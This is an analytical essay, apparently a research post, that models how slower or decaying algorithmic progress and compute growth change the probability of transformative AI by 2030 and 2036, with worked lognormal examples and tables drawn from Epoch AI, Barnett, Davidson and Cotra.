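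Epoch AI now publishes the same kind of score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, finds that the best score grew around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since September 2024, a difference small enough to come from the choice of dates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, scored 167, or 17 points more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. On this index, the growth rate roughly doubled in 2024 and has stayed about the same since.

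Another check uses training time instead of capability benchmarks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year, or a halving every nine months, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the years up to 2023. But the figure is a seven-year total, so a recent slowdown might not show up in it. It also measures catch-up to a very old model, so it is weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

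### What reasoning models added

Steady growth in capability could still hide slower progress in pre-training if other improvements made up for it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Even if the two had used the same compute, algorithms would have had to become 28 times more efficient in five months to explain the difference.

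No one thinks training improved that quickly. GPT-5 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.5 doesn't, so comparing them overstates the gains from training, because some come from extra compute at the time of use. Reasoning has a large effect. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scores 2.16, higher than the much bigger GPT-4.5, which came out later. In the Rosetta Stone data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

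Learning to reason is partly a one-time gain, because a developer can switch from no reasoning to reasoning only once. Comparing reasoning models only with each other excludes the gain from that switch. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the Rosetta Stone score rose from 2.28 to 2.65, or about 0.55 a year. On the Epoch index, o1 scored about 142, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 25 points higher 21 months later, a gain of about 14 points a year. Growth before April 2024 was closer to 8 points a year. If the switch accounted for all of the faster growth, the rate should have dropped back towards 8, but by September 2026 it hadn't.

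The timing of the acceleration also doesn't fit well with reasoning models as its cause. The Rosetta Stone team places it several months before the first reasoning models, although a date estimated from so few models could easily be a few months out. Better data could have started the acceleration earlier. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho favours data over scale as a cause of recent gains.

Continued growth among reasoning models could still depend on temporary conditions, because developers who start with little post-training can increase it much faster than their total compute. If post-training began at 1% of the compute used for pre-training and grew tenfold relative to it each year, it would match pre-training in two years. After that it could grow only as fast as the company's total compute, unless the company took compute from pre-training. Letting models think for longer has a similar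 limit, because each answer uses more compute. Both limits would slow capability growth even if developers kept finding new algorithms at the same rate.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the recent growth is of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve. Published scores show that the combined effect of better algorithms, more compute and longer reasoning hasn't slowed, but they don't show whether any one of the three has.

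### Which path is most plausible?

A gradual decay from 3× or more is the most plausible path to 2036. It requires only that research budgets and chip supplies grow more slowly than they have, which must happen eventually because they would otherwise outgrow the economy. If the rate starts above 3×, it might not fall to 3× until around the end of the decade.

A steady 3× is the next most plausible assumption, and for 2030 alone it is about as plausible as decay. Companies still have several years of planned growth in compute, and the capability data show no sign of a change in trend. Over ten years, though, a steady 3× would require more room for improvement than Epoch AI's staff expected, plus either returns to research at the high end of the estimates or an enormous increase in research effort.

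A steady 1.3× starting now is less plausible. That rate matches the older fields Grace studied and Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms, but it applies to TAI only if most of the progress measured since 2020 is irrelevant to it. A rate near 1.3× is more plausible at the end of a long decline, after growth in research effort has slowed to that of an ordinary industry.

The least plausible scenario is that efficiency levels off before 2030. That would require a ceiling just above today's methods that also blocks gains from better data and post-training. About a fifth of the ceilings given in Epoch AI's 2023 poll were low enough to cut progress before 2030, and that share should be lower after three more years without a visible limit. The scenario still deserves some weight because nearly half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied hardly improved at all.

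## How much do slower or decaying rates change the probability by 2030 and 2036?

A slower algorithmic rate always lowers the probability that effective compute passes the requirement by a given year, but the size of the drop depends on where the requirement probably lies. If it is probably just above today's largest training runs, hardware growth will be enough to reach it, and slower algorithmic progress makes little difference. The rate also makes little difference to the 2030 probability if the requirement is probably so far away that effective compute won't reach it by then even with fast algorithmic progress. The rate matters most in the years when effective compute is moving through the range where the requirement is most likely to lie.

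### A model small enough to check by hand

The model below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with a largest training run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. Nobody has reported a run of that size. The figure extrapolates from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 at 4× a year, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval (4× to 6×) for growth in training compute. Physical compute keeps growing 4× a year until the end of 2030, when it reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP, then grows 2× a year to about 6.5×10³¹ FLOP by the end of 2036.

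The compute requirement is lognormally distributed, so its order of magnitude follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM. The median is either 10³¹ or 10³⁵ FLOP with late-2026 algorithms. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP for the lower median and between 10³² and 10³⁸ FLOP for the higher one.

Both medians are close to published guesses. Davidson's best guess for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which becomes 10³⁵ if algorithms have improved about 1.4× a year since then. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, estimated a median of about 10³² FLOP for TAI with that year's algorithms, also with a spread of about 3 OOM. His median becomes 10³¹ if algorithms have improved 2× a year since then.

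TAI hasn't arrived, so the model also rules out every requirement below 4×10²⁷ FLOP and spreads the lost probability over the rest. With E for effective compute in OOM, m for the median and s for the spread, the probability that the requirement is met by year T is

P = (Φ(z_T) − Φ(z₀)) / (1 − Φ(z₀)), where z = (E − m)/s

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and z₀ is calculated from effective compute in late 2026. With the 10³¹ median and steady algorithmic progress of 3× a year, E reaches 31.92 by the end of 2030, the sum of 27.60 from the starting run, 2.41 from hardware and 1.91 from algorithms. That gives Φ(z_T) = 0.62 and Φ(z₀) = 0.13, so P = 0.49/0.87, or 56%.

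| Algorithmic progress after 2026 | Gain by end of 2030 / 2036 (OOM) | Median 10³¹: by 2030 | by 2036 | Median 10³⁵: by 2030 | by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 28% | 55% | 4% | 14% |
| Steady 1.3× a year | 0.5 / 1.1 | 35% | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| 3× a year, halving every 3 years | 1.2 / 1.9 | 47% | 79% | 10% | 32% |
| Steady 3× a year | 1.9 / 4.8 | 56% | 96% | 15% | 70% |
| Steady 10× a year | 4.0 / – | 82% | – | 37% | – |

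The last row stops at 2030 because ten years at 10× per year would mean a ten-billion-fold gain, far above the median ceiling in Epoch AI's staff poll.

The rule that excludes requirements below 4×10²⁷ FLOP has a real effect only with the lower median, where it removes 13% of the original distribution. With the higher median it removes less than 1%. The rule is also blunt, because a large enough run might fail to produce TAI if its developers used it badly, and the compute requirement would then have been met without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's 2023 model makes low requirements less likely without ruling them out. It treats TAI as arriving at random, at a rate that rises with the compute in use, and lowers that rate after each stretch of years in which runs of 10¹⁷, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP failed to produce it.

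### Why decay costs little by 2030 and a lot by 2036

A rate that starts at 3× and halves every three years falls to about 1.5× by the end of 2030. This decaying path is 0.7 OOM behind a steady 3× path by 2030 and 2.9 OOM behind by 2036.

With a spread of 3 OOM, each OOM of effective compute adds at most 13 to 15 percentage points, and that much only near the median. The decay therefore lowers the 2030 probability by 10 points with the lower median and 5 with the higher one. It lowers the 2036 probability by 18 and 37 points, respectively. The 37-point drop is so large because steady progress would have pushed effective compute past 10³⁵ FLOP, the peak of the curve, while the decaying path stops more than one OOM short. With the lower median, both paths have passed the peak by 2036 and differ only in how much of the upper tail they cover.

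A difference of five percentage points is still a third of the 15% probability under steady progress. Someone deciding whether to prepare for TAI by 2030 at all may care more about the relative difference than the absolute one.

The speed of the decay matters too. If the rate halves every six years instead of every three, the probability by 2036 with the higher median is 45%, roughly a third of the way from the fast decay (32%) to no decay (70%). The starting rate matters more for the near date. If progress starts at 10× a year, Ho's best guess, and halves every three years, the probability is 66% by 2030 and 93% by 2036 with the lower median, and 21% and 59% with the higher one. Both 2030 figures are higher than under steady 3× growth and both 2036 figures are lower, so expecting fast progress now and a slowdown soon should raise a forecaster's probability for 2030 and lower it for 2036.

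Raising the median requirement from 10³¹ to 10³⁵ adds 4 OOM to the effective compute needed, regardless of the forecast year. Cutting algorithmic progress from 3× a year to none removes 1.9 OOM of effective compute by 2030 and 4.8 OOM by 2036. The requirement therefore matters more for 2030. Raising it lowers the probability under steady 3× growth from 56% to 15%, while removing algorithmic progress lowers it to 28%. Algorithmic progress matters more for 2036, when removing it lowers the probability from 96% to 55%, compared with 70% under the higher requirement.

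If a forecaster weights both medians equally, steady 3× growth in algorithmic efficiency implies about a 36% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 83% by 2036, while the decaying path implies 28% and 56%.

### The compute path underneath

Every row of the table assumes the same growth in physical compute, which alone adds 2.4 OOM by 2030 and 4.2 OOM by 2036. An error in that assumption would shift all the rows in the same direction.

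The forecast's starting value may be too high. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained its newest flagship on about 100,000 chips over 90 to 120 days. The article gives no FLOP figure, but assuming each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run took 8×10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of the forecast's starting value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next such run to use 400,000 chips, which on the same assumption would take 3 to 4×10²⁷ FLOP, but he gave no date. Starting from 10²⁷ instead lowers the steady 3× probabilities for 2030 from 56% to 50% and from 15% to 11%.

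The level at the end of 2030 is easier to defend. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power as the first constraint and chip manufacturing next. The model passes that level around the end of 2029 and is five times above it a year later. If 2×10²⁹ FLOP were the largest feasible run by the end of 2030, steady 3× progress would give 46% and 10%. These are almost the same as the probabilities in the row for decaying progress, because a fivefold reduction in physical compute (0.7 OOM) lowers effective compute by about as much as the decay does.

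Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that training compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely keep growing exponentially to the end of the decade. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible threats to this growth, and notes that automating research would speed it up.

Compute growth could slow after 2030 because larger clusters take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a cluster of over 100,000 chips usually takes one to two years, although xAI built its Colossus cluster of that size in 122 days. A cluster ten times larger needs over a gigawatt of power and usually takes several years to install. Meta's Hyperion site, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Developers therefore have to commit to bigger clusters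 earlier, before they know how much revenue the previous generation of models can generate.

Even 2× a year could be too fast by the mid-2030s. A training run processes its data in sequential batches, and past a certain size, larger batches help less and less. Larger models also need more batches, so the time chips spend communicating limits how much compute fits into a run of fixed length. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated this limit at 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP with the chip networks of the time. The model's 6.5×10³¹ FLOP for 2036 is within that range, but reaching it would require either a limit near the top of the range or better networks.

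### What would put 2036 below 10%

With the inputs in the table, the probability by 2036 stays above 10% even if algorithmic progress stops completely. Hardware growth alone gives 14% with the higher median, because a spread of 3 orders of magnitude leaves a fair chance that the requirement is much lower than 10³⁵.

A narrower spread changes this. If the spread is 2 OOM and the median stays at 10³⁵ FLOP, the probabilities by 2036 are

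- 6% with no algorithmic progress
- 15% with steady 1.3× a year
- 25% with 3× a year, halving every three years
- 79% with steady 3× a year

The probability is exactly 10% when algorithms improve about 1.15× a year. So to arrive at 10%, even a forecaster with a high median and a narrow spread has to expect algorithms to improve more slowly over the next ten years than Cotra assumed in 2020.

Narrowing the spread of the compute requirement for TAI lowers forecasts that assume slow progress and raises those that assume fast progress. With a 3-OOM spread around 10³⁵ FLOP, about 9% of the distribution lies below 10³¹ FLOP, compared with about 2% for a 2-OOM spread. Under steady 3× growth, however, the narrower spread raises the probability by 2036 from 70% to 79%, because effective compute has passed the median requirement by then and less of the distribution lies above the level reached.

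The other way to get below 10% is to assume a higher median requirement. The table gives the median requirement, with 2026 algorithms, at which the probability by 2036 is 10%.

| Algorithmic progress after 2026 | Spread of 3 OOM | Spread of 2 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4×10³⁵ FLOP | 2×10³⁴ FLOP |
| Steady 1.3× a year | 6×10³⁶ | 3×10³⁵ |
| 3× a year, halving every 3 years | 3×10³⁷ | 2×10³⁶ |
| Steady 3× a year | 3×10⁴⁰ | 10³⁹ |

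A median of 3×10³⁷ FLOP is higher than Davidson's best guess, even though his figure is for the less efficient algorithms of 2020. A median of 3×10⁴⁰ is close to Cotra's evolution anchor. Few forecasters who accept the compute framework have medians this high.

Slower hardware growth would also lower the probability. If training runs reached only 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the probability by 2036, using the 10³⁵ median and the wide spread, would be 9% with a halt in algorithmic progress and 24% with the decaying path.

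Pessimism about algorithms alone does not easily bring the probability of TAI by 2036 below 10%. A forecast that low requires near-certainty that no low-compute route to TAI exists, much slower hardware progress, or a reason from outside the compute framework. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have had reasons from outside the framework, since their own probability of TAI was far below what Cotra's model gave with their inputs.

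### Published models with a different requirement

Other models also depend strongly on the requirement. Davidson's model reached full automation around 2040 with a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, and in 2032 when Crox lowered only that input. Barnett reported in 2023 that with 10³³ FLOP and 2022 algorithms, the same model gave a median of about 2032 for world economic growth above 30% a year. Because that growth and full automation are different milestones, the eight years between Barnett's date and Davidson's are only a rough measure of the effect of a requirement 3 OOM lower.

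The algorithmic rate has a smaller effect in the same model. A commenter on Barnett's 2023 post estimated that if algorithms improved 2× a year instead of Davidson's 1.3×, the timeline would shorten by about three years. Matching the 2× rate required raising the returns to software research from 1.25 to about 3.5. The commenter added that the reduction would be larger for longer timelines. The illustrative model behaves the same way, because the effect of a faster rate compounds over time.

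In Cotra's framework, spending can affect the forecast more than algorithmic efficiency does. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* finds that spending explains more of the difference in output between Cotra's inputs and the forecasting tournament's than any other input the tournament covered. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time for spending adds 1.2 orders of magnitude in a decade, while the superforecasters' 8.4 years adds less than 0.4. The comparison lengthens Cotra's figure only slightly, to 3 years, and mostly disregards the tournament's answers on spending because its forecasts for 2024 and 2030 looked so wrong.

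### Barnett's 2% and the reply of 28%

In a 2023 post, Barnett made a compute-based case for TAI within a few decades. He derived his compute requirement from the Direct Approach, the method behind Epoch AI's 57% probability of TAI by 2030. He regarded the method's result as an upper bound and lowered it by a few orders of magnitude to get a median of 10³² FLOP.

One commenter thought this was still far too high. GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the commenter found it reasonable to expect TAI after another 4 OOM, similar to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Barnett answered that his figure was in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. By that measure, he argued, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was closer to 3 OOM than 2, so 10³² was only about 2.3 more steps of that size.

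Events since then count somewhat against the commenter's lower figure. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year from mid-2023, a run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. That is slightly above the commenter's 10²⁹, and TAI hasn't arrived. The evidence is weak, because the run is a projection and 4 OOM was only the commenter's most likely value, but it favours the upper part of the range.

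Barnett's post originally gave a 2% probability of transformative AI before 2030. A commenter noted that Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, gave about 28%. Barnett's median requirement differs from that by one order of magnitude, which can't explain a fourteenfold difference in probability.

Barnett's number was lower partly because Davidson's model assumes no deliberate delays, regulation or war, and could itself be wrong. Barnett also thought robots were too unimpressive to transform the economy in a few years. The forecasts' targets differed too, since Davidson's model dates the point at which AI could do every task, while Barnett's definition of TAI required visible effects, such as world output or energy use rising at least 30% above its previous peak, or fewer than a billion people left alive.

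The commenter accepted most of these reasons but thought Barnett gave them too much weight. The commenter argued that if AI progress were fast, there should still be at least a 20% chance of no major delay. A fifth of 28% is nearly 6%, about three times Barnett's figure. Uncertainty about the model should also have raised Barnett's 2%, the commenter argued, because that figure could be too low by much more than it could be too high. The commenter answered the point about robots by suggesting that AI might speed up the few industries that matter most, with people doing the physical work.

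Barnett conceded that 3–6% would have been better. The problem arose partly because he had drawn his distribution with the sliders of a forecasting website, which made it hard to combine almost no probability before 2027 with a rapid rise afterwards. He changed the figure to 5% and later to 18%, and said most of the change came from a better compromise in drawing the curve rather than a change of mind.

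A forecast can therefore move from 2% to 18% without any change in the algorithmic rate or the compute requirement. In the illustrative table, going from a steady 1.3× to a steady 3× changes the 2030 probability by about as much. Disagreements about near-term probabilities are often about delays, even when they appear to be about compute.

### Why passing the requirement isn't the same as having TAI

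Compute-only models tend to give probabilities that are too high for near dates, because they count TAI as achieved once a sufficient training run is affordable. Epoch AI's 2023 model, for instance, put a 10% probability on TAI by 2025, which illustrates how much weight such models place on the first few years. TAI hasn't arrived, but that doesn't refute a 10% forecast.

The largest training run developers actually do is smaller than the largest they could afford, and the gap is widest when compute grows fastest. Barnett expected developers to scale up gradually even if they had the chips, because a failure at an untested size would waste a lot of money. He also expected commercial developers to keep most of their compute for serving customers.

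The training run also has to succeed, which requires data and tasks suited to the abilities developers want. Barnett doubted that data in general would run out but thought that particular kinds might, and his main example is robotics. Training models in simulation is cheap, but how well that training carries over to physical machines is poorly understood. A shortage of robotics data could delay the automation of physical work until long after the compute requirement for intellectual work had been met.

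A transformative system takes time to develop and deploy before it has effects. Barnett guessed three to nine months for pre-training, six to twelve months for fine-tuning and safety evaluation, and one to three years for deployment, even without new regulation. Deployment also requires chips. In 2023 he calculated that the world's AI hardware could run at most about 10 million AI workers if each needed as much computation as a human brain, compared with a human workforce of about 3 billion. The stock of chips has grown a great deal since, but training a transformative model still doesn't supply the hardware to run it everywhere.

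The importance of the lag between training a system and reaching TAI depends on how the forecast defines TAI. If TAI means a system whose wide use *would* transform the world, deployment time doesn't count and the lag is short. If it means a world already transformed, as in Barnett's definition, the lag can outweigh everything in the table. Another critic of his post objected that he seemed to treat the step from a trained system to an economic explosion as certain, when early systems might be expensive, uneven and slow to improve. Barnett replied that the long tail of his distribution was meant to cover such delays. He also expected the systems to be affordable to run, because an AI that needed as much computation as the brain is usually estimated to use would cost about as much as human wages.

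Other omissions make timelines look too long. AI systems may speed up research, and Epoch AI thinks models that simply extend trends can overstate the chance of very long timelines. These omissions matter more for forecasts of the 2030s and beyond than for the next four years.

A lag between training and impact lowers the probability for both dates. The estimates below assume that no system trained by the end of 2026 is good enough, and that the effects of TAI appear two years after the first sufficient training run, the middle of Barnett's range for deployment. With steady 3× progress, the lag reduces the probability by 2030 from 56% to 24% with the lower median and from 15% to 3% with the higher. It reduces the probability by 2036 from 96% to 90% and from 70% to 50%, respectively. For 2030, the lag lowers the probability slightly more than stopping all algorithmic progress today would,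 which leaves 28% and 4%.

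## Does a lower measured rate always mean a later date?

A lower rate means a later date only if the amount of effective compute still needed stays the same. The worked examples with a 6-OOM gap assumed that it does. But researchers don't observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate how much of the improvement in models came from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms and data. If they attribute less of the improvement to algorithms, they attribute more to compute, so a forecaster who extrapolates capability gets nearly the same date.

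### Dividing the growth in capability

On the capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where k is the effect of compute and b the quality of algorithms and data, yearly growth in capability is

capability growth = k × ln(yearly growth in compute) + yearly rise in b

Models that set a record at release improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If physical compute grows 4.5× a year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.50 a year. The table applies this to four of the paper's estimates of k.

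| Source of k | k | From compute | From algorithms | Total | Algorithmic rate | Pace left if algorithmic gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 2.7× | 61% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 4× | 54% |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 5× | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 20× | 31% |

The algorithmic rates differ by a factor of seven, but the totals differ by only 7%. The totals are close because b is a remainder, so the two parts have to add up to roughly the same trend. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that any of the divisions is right.

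Two other pieces of evidence on the division conflict. For one of them, the Rosetta Stone paper compares models released at different dates with about the same training compute. Capability at a fixed level of compute rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, which matches the LLaMA 3.1 row. Each trend is based on 3 to 10 models, and the paper treats these trends as less reliable than its main estimates.

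*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) instead divides the reduction in the time people need for consulting, data analysis and management tasks with a language model's help. It attributes about 56% of the reduction to compute and 44% to algorithms, close to the LLaMA 2 row. If compute grows 4.5× a year, a 44% share implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.3× a year. The 44% is also a remainder and includes users getting better at working with the models. If the newer models in the comparison also had more compute, the 56% includes some of the benefit of their better algorithms.

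### When one input slows

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when capability will be 1.65 units higher, which is three years of growth at the recent trend. By the Rosetta Stone team's conversion, a model at that level could complete software tasks that take a person about 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The table shows how many years it would take to reach that level.

| Measured algorithmic rate | Both inputs keep growing | Algorithmic gains stop | Compute stops growing |
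|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 4× | 2.9 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 5× | 2.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 20× | 2.8 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

While compute and algorithmic efficiency both keep growing, choosing 2.7× instead of 20× moves the date by about ten weeks. The lower measured rate gives a later date if compute stops growing, but an earlier date if algorithmic gains stop, because it attributes more of past progress to compute, which continues to grow.

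Compute growth could slow because returns are uncertain. Epoch AI expects investors to scale step by step, releasing products and checking the revenue before they commit more. If annual compute growth fell by half, measured in orders of magnitude, from 4.5× to about 2.1×, and algorithmic efficiency kept growing at the same rate, the wait would be 4.4 years at a measured algorithmic rate of 2.7× and 3.4 years at 20×.

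A comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, uses the same reasoning. The commenter reads the study as showing that algorithms contributed about as much as compute and data. On that reading, a permanent ban on training runs larger than today's would at most roughly double timelines, because researchers find better algorithms through many small runs that the ban would allow. In the table, stopping compute growth multiplies the wait by about 2.6 at a measured rate of 2.7×, but by only 1.4 at 20×. The commenter's "at most" therefore depends on algorithms having supplied at least half of past progress.

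The split of past progress between compute and algorithms doesn't affect the forecast if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. They forecast task length by multiplying the planned growth in compute by the past ratio of growth in task length to growth in compute, so the algorithmic rate isn't an input. Suppose task length doubles every seven months and compute grows 4× a year. With their slope of 0.45 between compute and task length, algorithms must have improved about 3.4× a year. With a slope of 0.6, the figure would be 1.8×, but the forecast would be the same, because the steeper slope raises the contribution of compute to growth in task length by as much as it lowers the contribution of algorithms.

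An effective-compute forecast depends on a target level of capability, and the choice of target can matter more than the rate of algorithmic progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets its effective-compute requirement by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, because its developers consider benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure whether an AI that can replace a company's coders needs to handle month-long tasks or century-long ones.

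The forecast also depends on whether each doubling of task length takes less effective compute than the last, as his preferred settings assume. When he instead assumed a constant amount per doubling and changed nothing else, the forecast moved five years later, to 2034. With a constant amount and the faster doubling time seen since 2024, the forecast was 2030.

### A requirement set from outside

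The oldest compute forecasts based their targets on the human brain. According to AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers' operations per second with the brain's and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made similar comparisons and expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. Cotra's report, Davidson's model and *GATE* also derive their compute requirements from the brain.

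An outside compute requirement can come from a scaling law instead of biology, as in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Lowering the model's projection of algorithmic progress doesn't change that requirement, so the forecast date moves later.

If the gap in effective compute is fixed at 6 orders of magnitude and compute grows 4.5× a year, closing the gap takes 5.5 years when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7× a year and 3.1 years when it grows 20× a year. The capability forecast moved by about ten weeks between the same two rates.

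A lower rate can lengthen the wait in two ways if the requirement refers to the algorithms of an earlier year, because it implies both less progress so far and slower progress from now on. Take a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a largest run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, the starting point of the illustrative probability model. The remaining gap is 3.1 OOM if algorithms have improved 3× a year for seven years, and 5.2 OOM if they have improved 1.5× a year.

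| Past rate | Future rate | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 2.7 |
| 3× | 1.5× | 3.7 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 6.2 |

Most of the delay comes from the lower past rate. That rate reduces the forecaster's estimate of how many 2020-equivalent FLOP went into the AI systems of 2026, but those systems can do the same things in all three rows. The lower estimate is a legitimate reason to move the date if the 10³⁴ requirement was estimated independently of language models, for example from the brain, because remeasuring language models wouldn't change it. A forecaster who also thinks current systems look close to transformative has conflicting evidence, and should lower the requirement somewhat instead of accepting the whole delay.

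### A requirement inferred from current models

Some forecasters, including Crox, start from what the best current models can do and guess how much more effective compute transformative AI would require. Because they express that requirement as a multiple of today's effective compute, an error in the past rate of algorithmic progress affects the estimates of both.

Suppose the best model was trained with 10²⁶ physical FLOP two years after the reference year, and the forecaster judges that full automation needs 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) more effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 3× a year since the reference year, the model's effective compute is 9×10²⁶ FLOP and the requirement is 9×10³¹. If it has grown 1.5× a year, they are 2.25×10²⁶ and 2.25×10³¹. Both are four times smaller, but the gap is still 5 OOM, so the date depends only on future growth. If physical compute grows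 4.5× a year, closing the gap takes 4.4 years with future algorithmic progress of 3× a year and 6.0 years with 1.5×.

A forecaster who lowers the rate but keeps the old requirement of 9×10³¹ gets a gap of 5.6 OOM and a wait of 6.8 years. This overstates the wait by about nine months, because the old requirement came from the rate the forecaster has just rejected.

The 5 OOM requirement may itself depend on the past rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett, for instance, estimated that about 2.3 more steps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were needed. If algorithms improved more slowly than he thought, that step was smaller, and so are the next 2.3. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the wait will be 2.3 times the gap between those models, whatever the algorithmic rate was. If he had instead based the requirement on animal brains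 or economic data, a lower future rate would have delayed the date.

### Inputs that have to change together

A forecaster who changes the algorithmic rate can check whether the new set of inputs still reproduces past capability growth. For example, with a rate of 1.3× a year, k kept at 0.20 and compute growing 4.5× a year, capability should have risen by about 0.35 units a year, which is well below the observed 0.55 and outside its interval.

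To match the trend, k would have to be about 0.31. The Rosetta Stone team's highest estimate is 0.22, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.24, and its method probably overstates k. So if a rate near 1.3× is meant to include data, post-training and longer reasoning, it is hard to reconcile with benchmark progress since 2023. Byrnes's estimate of about 30% a year covers only core training algorithms, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

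The same check applies to requirements borrowed from older forecasts. The higher median in the illustrative probability model, 10³⁵ FLOP, is Davidson's 10³⁶ converted on the assumption that algorithms have improved about 1.4× a year since 2020. Someone who believes the rate was 3× should convert Davidson's figure to about 5×10³² FLOP. With steady 3× progress after 2026, the probability of meeting the requirement by 2030 is then 37%, compared with 15% at the 10³⁵ median. Forecasters can combine a fast future rate with a requirement that assumes slow past progress, but they should say that they are predicting an acceleration.

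*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown about 4× a year and cites an estimate of 6× a year for algorithmic efficiency. It multiplies hardware, investment and algorithms into a single growth rate for effective compute, which it conservatively puts at about 10× a year. A single rate like this can describe a period in which all three grew together, but it is a poor guide to what happens if one slows, because part of the measured algorithmic gain may depend on growth in compute.

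Gundlach and colleagues found this dependence in the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The forecasting post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts software progress at roughly 4× a year, but warns that none of the estimates behind that figure account for multipliers that grow with compute.

Suppose compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, measured against the same baseline algorithm used to state the compute requirement. Suppose also that part of the efficiency gain comes from an architecture whose scaling exponent is 1.3 times the old one's, so that this part grows as compute to the power 0.3. It contributes about 1.6× a year, and new ideas contribute the other 1.9×. If compute growth falls to 2×, the scale-dependent part falls to about 1.2× and the total algorithmic rate to about 2.4×, even though new ideas still contribute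 1.9×. If the remaining gap in effective compute is six orders of magnitude, a forecaster who kept the 3× rate would expect to wait 7.7 years, and one who accounted for its dependence on compute growth would expect to wait 8.9.
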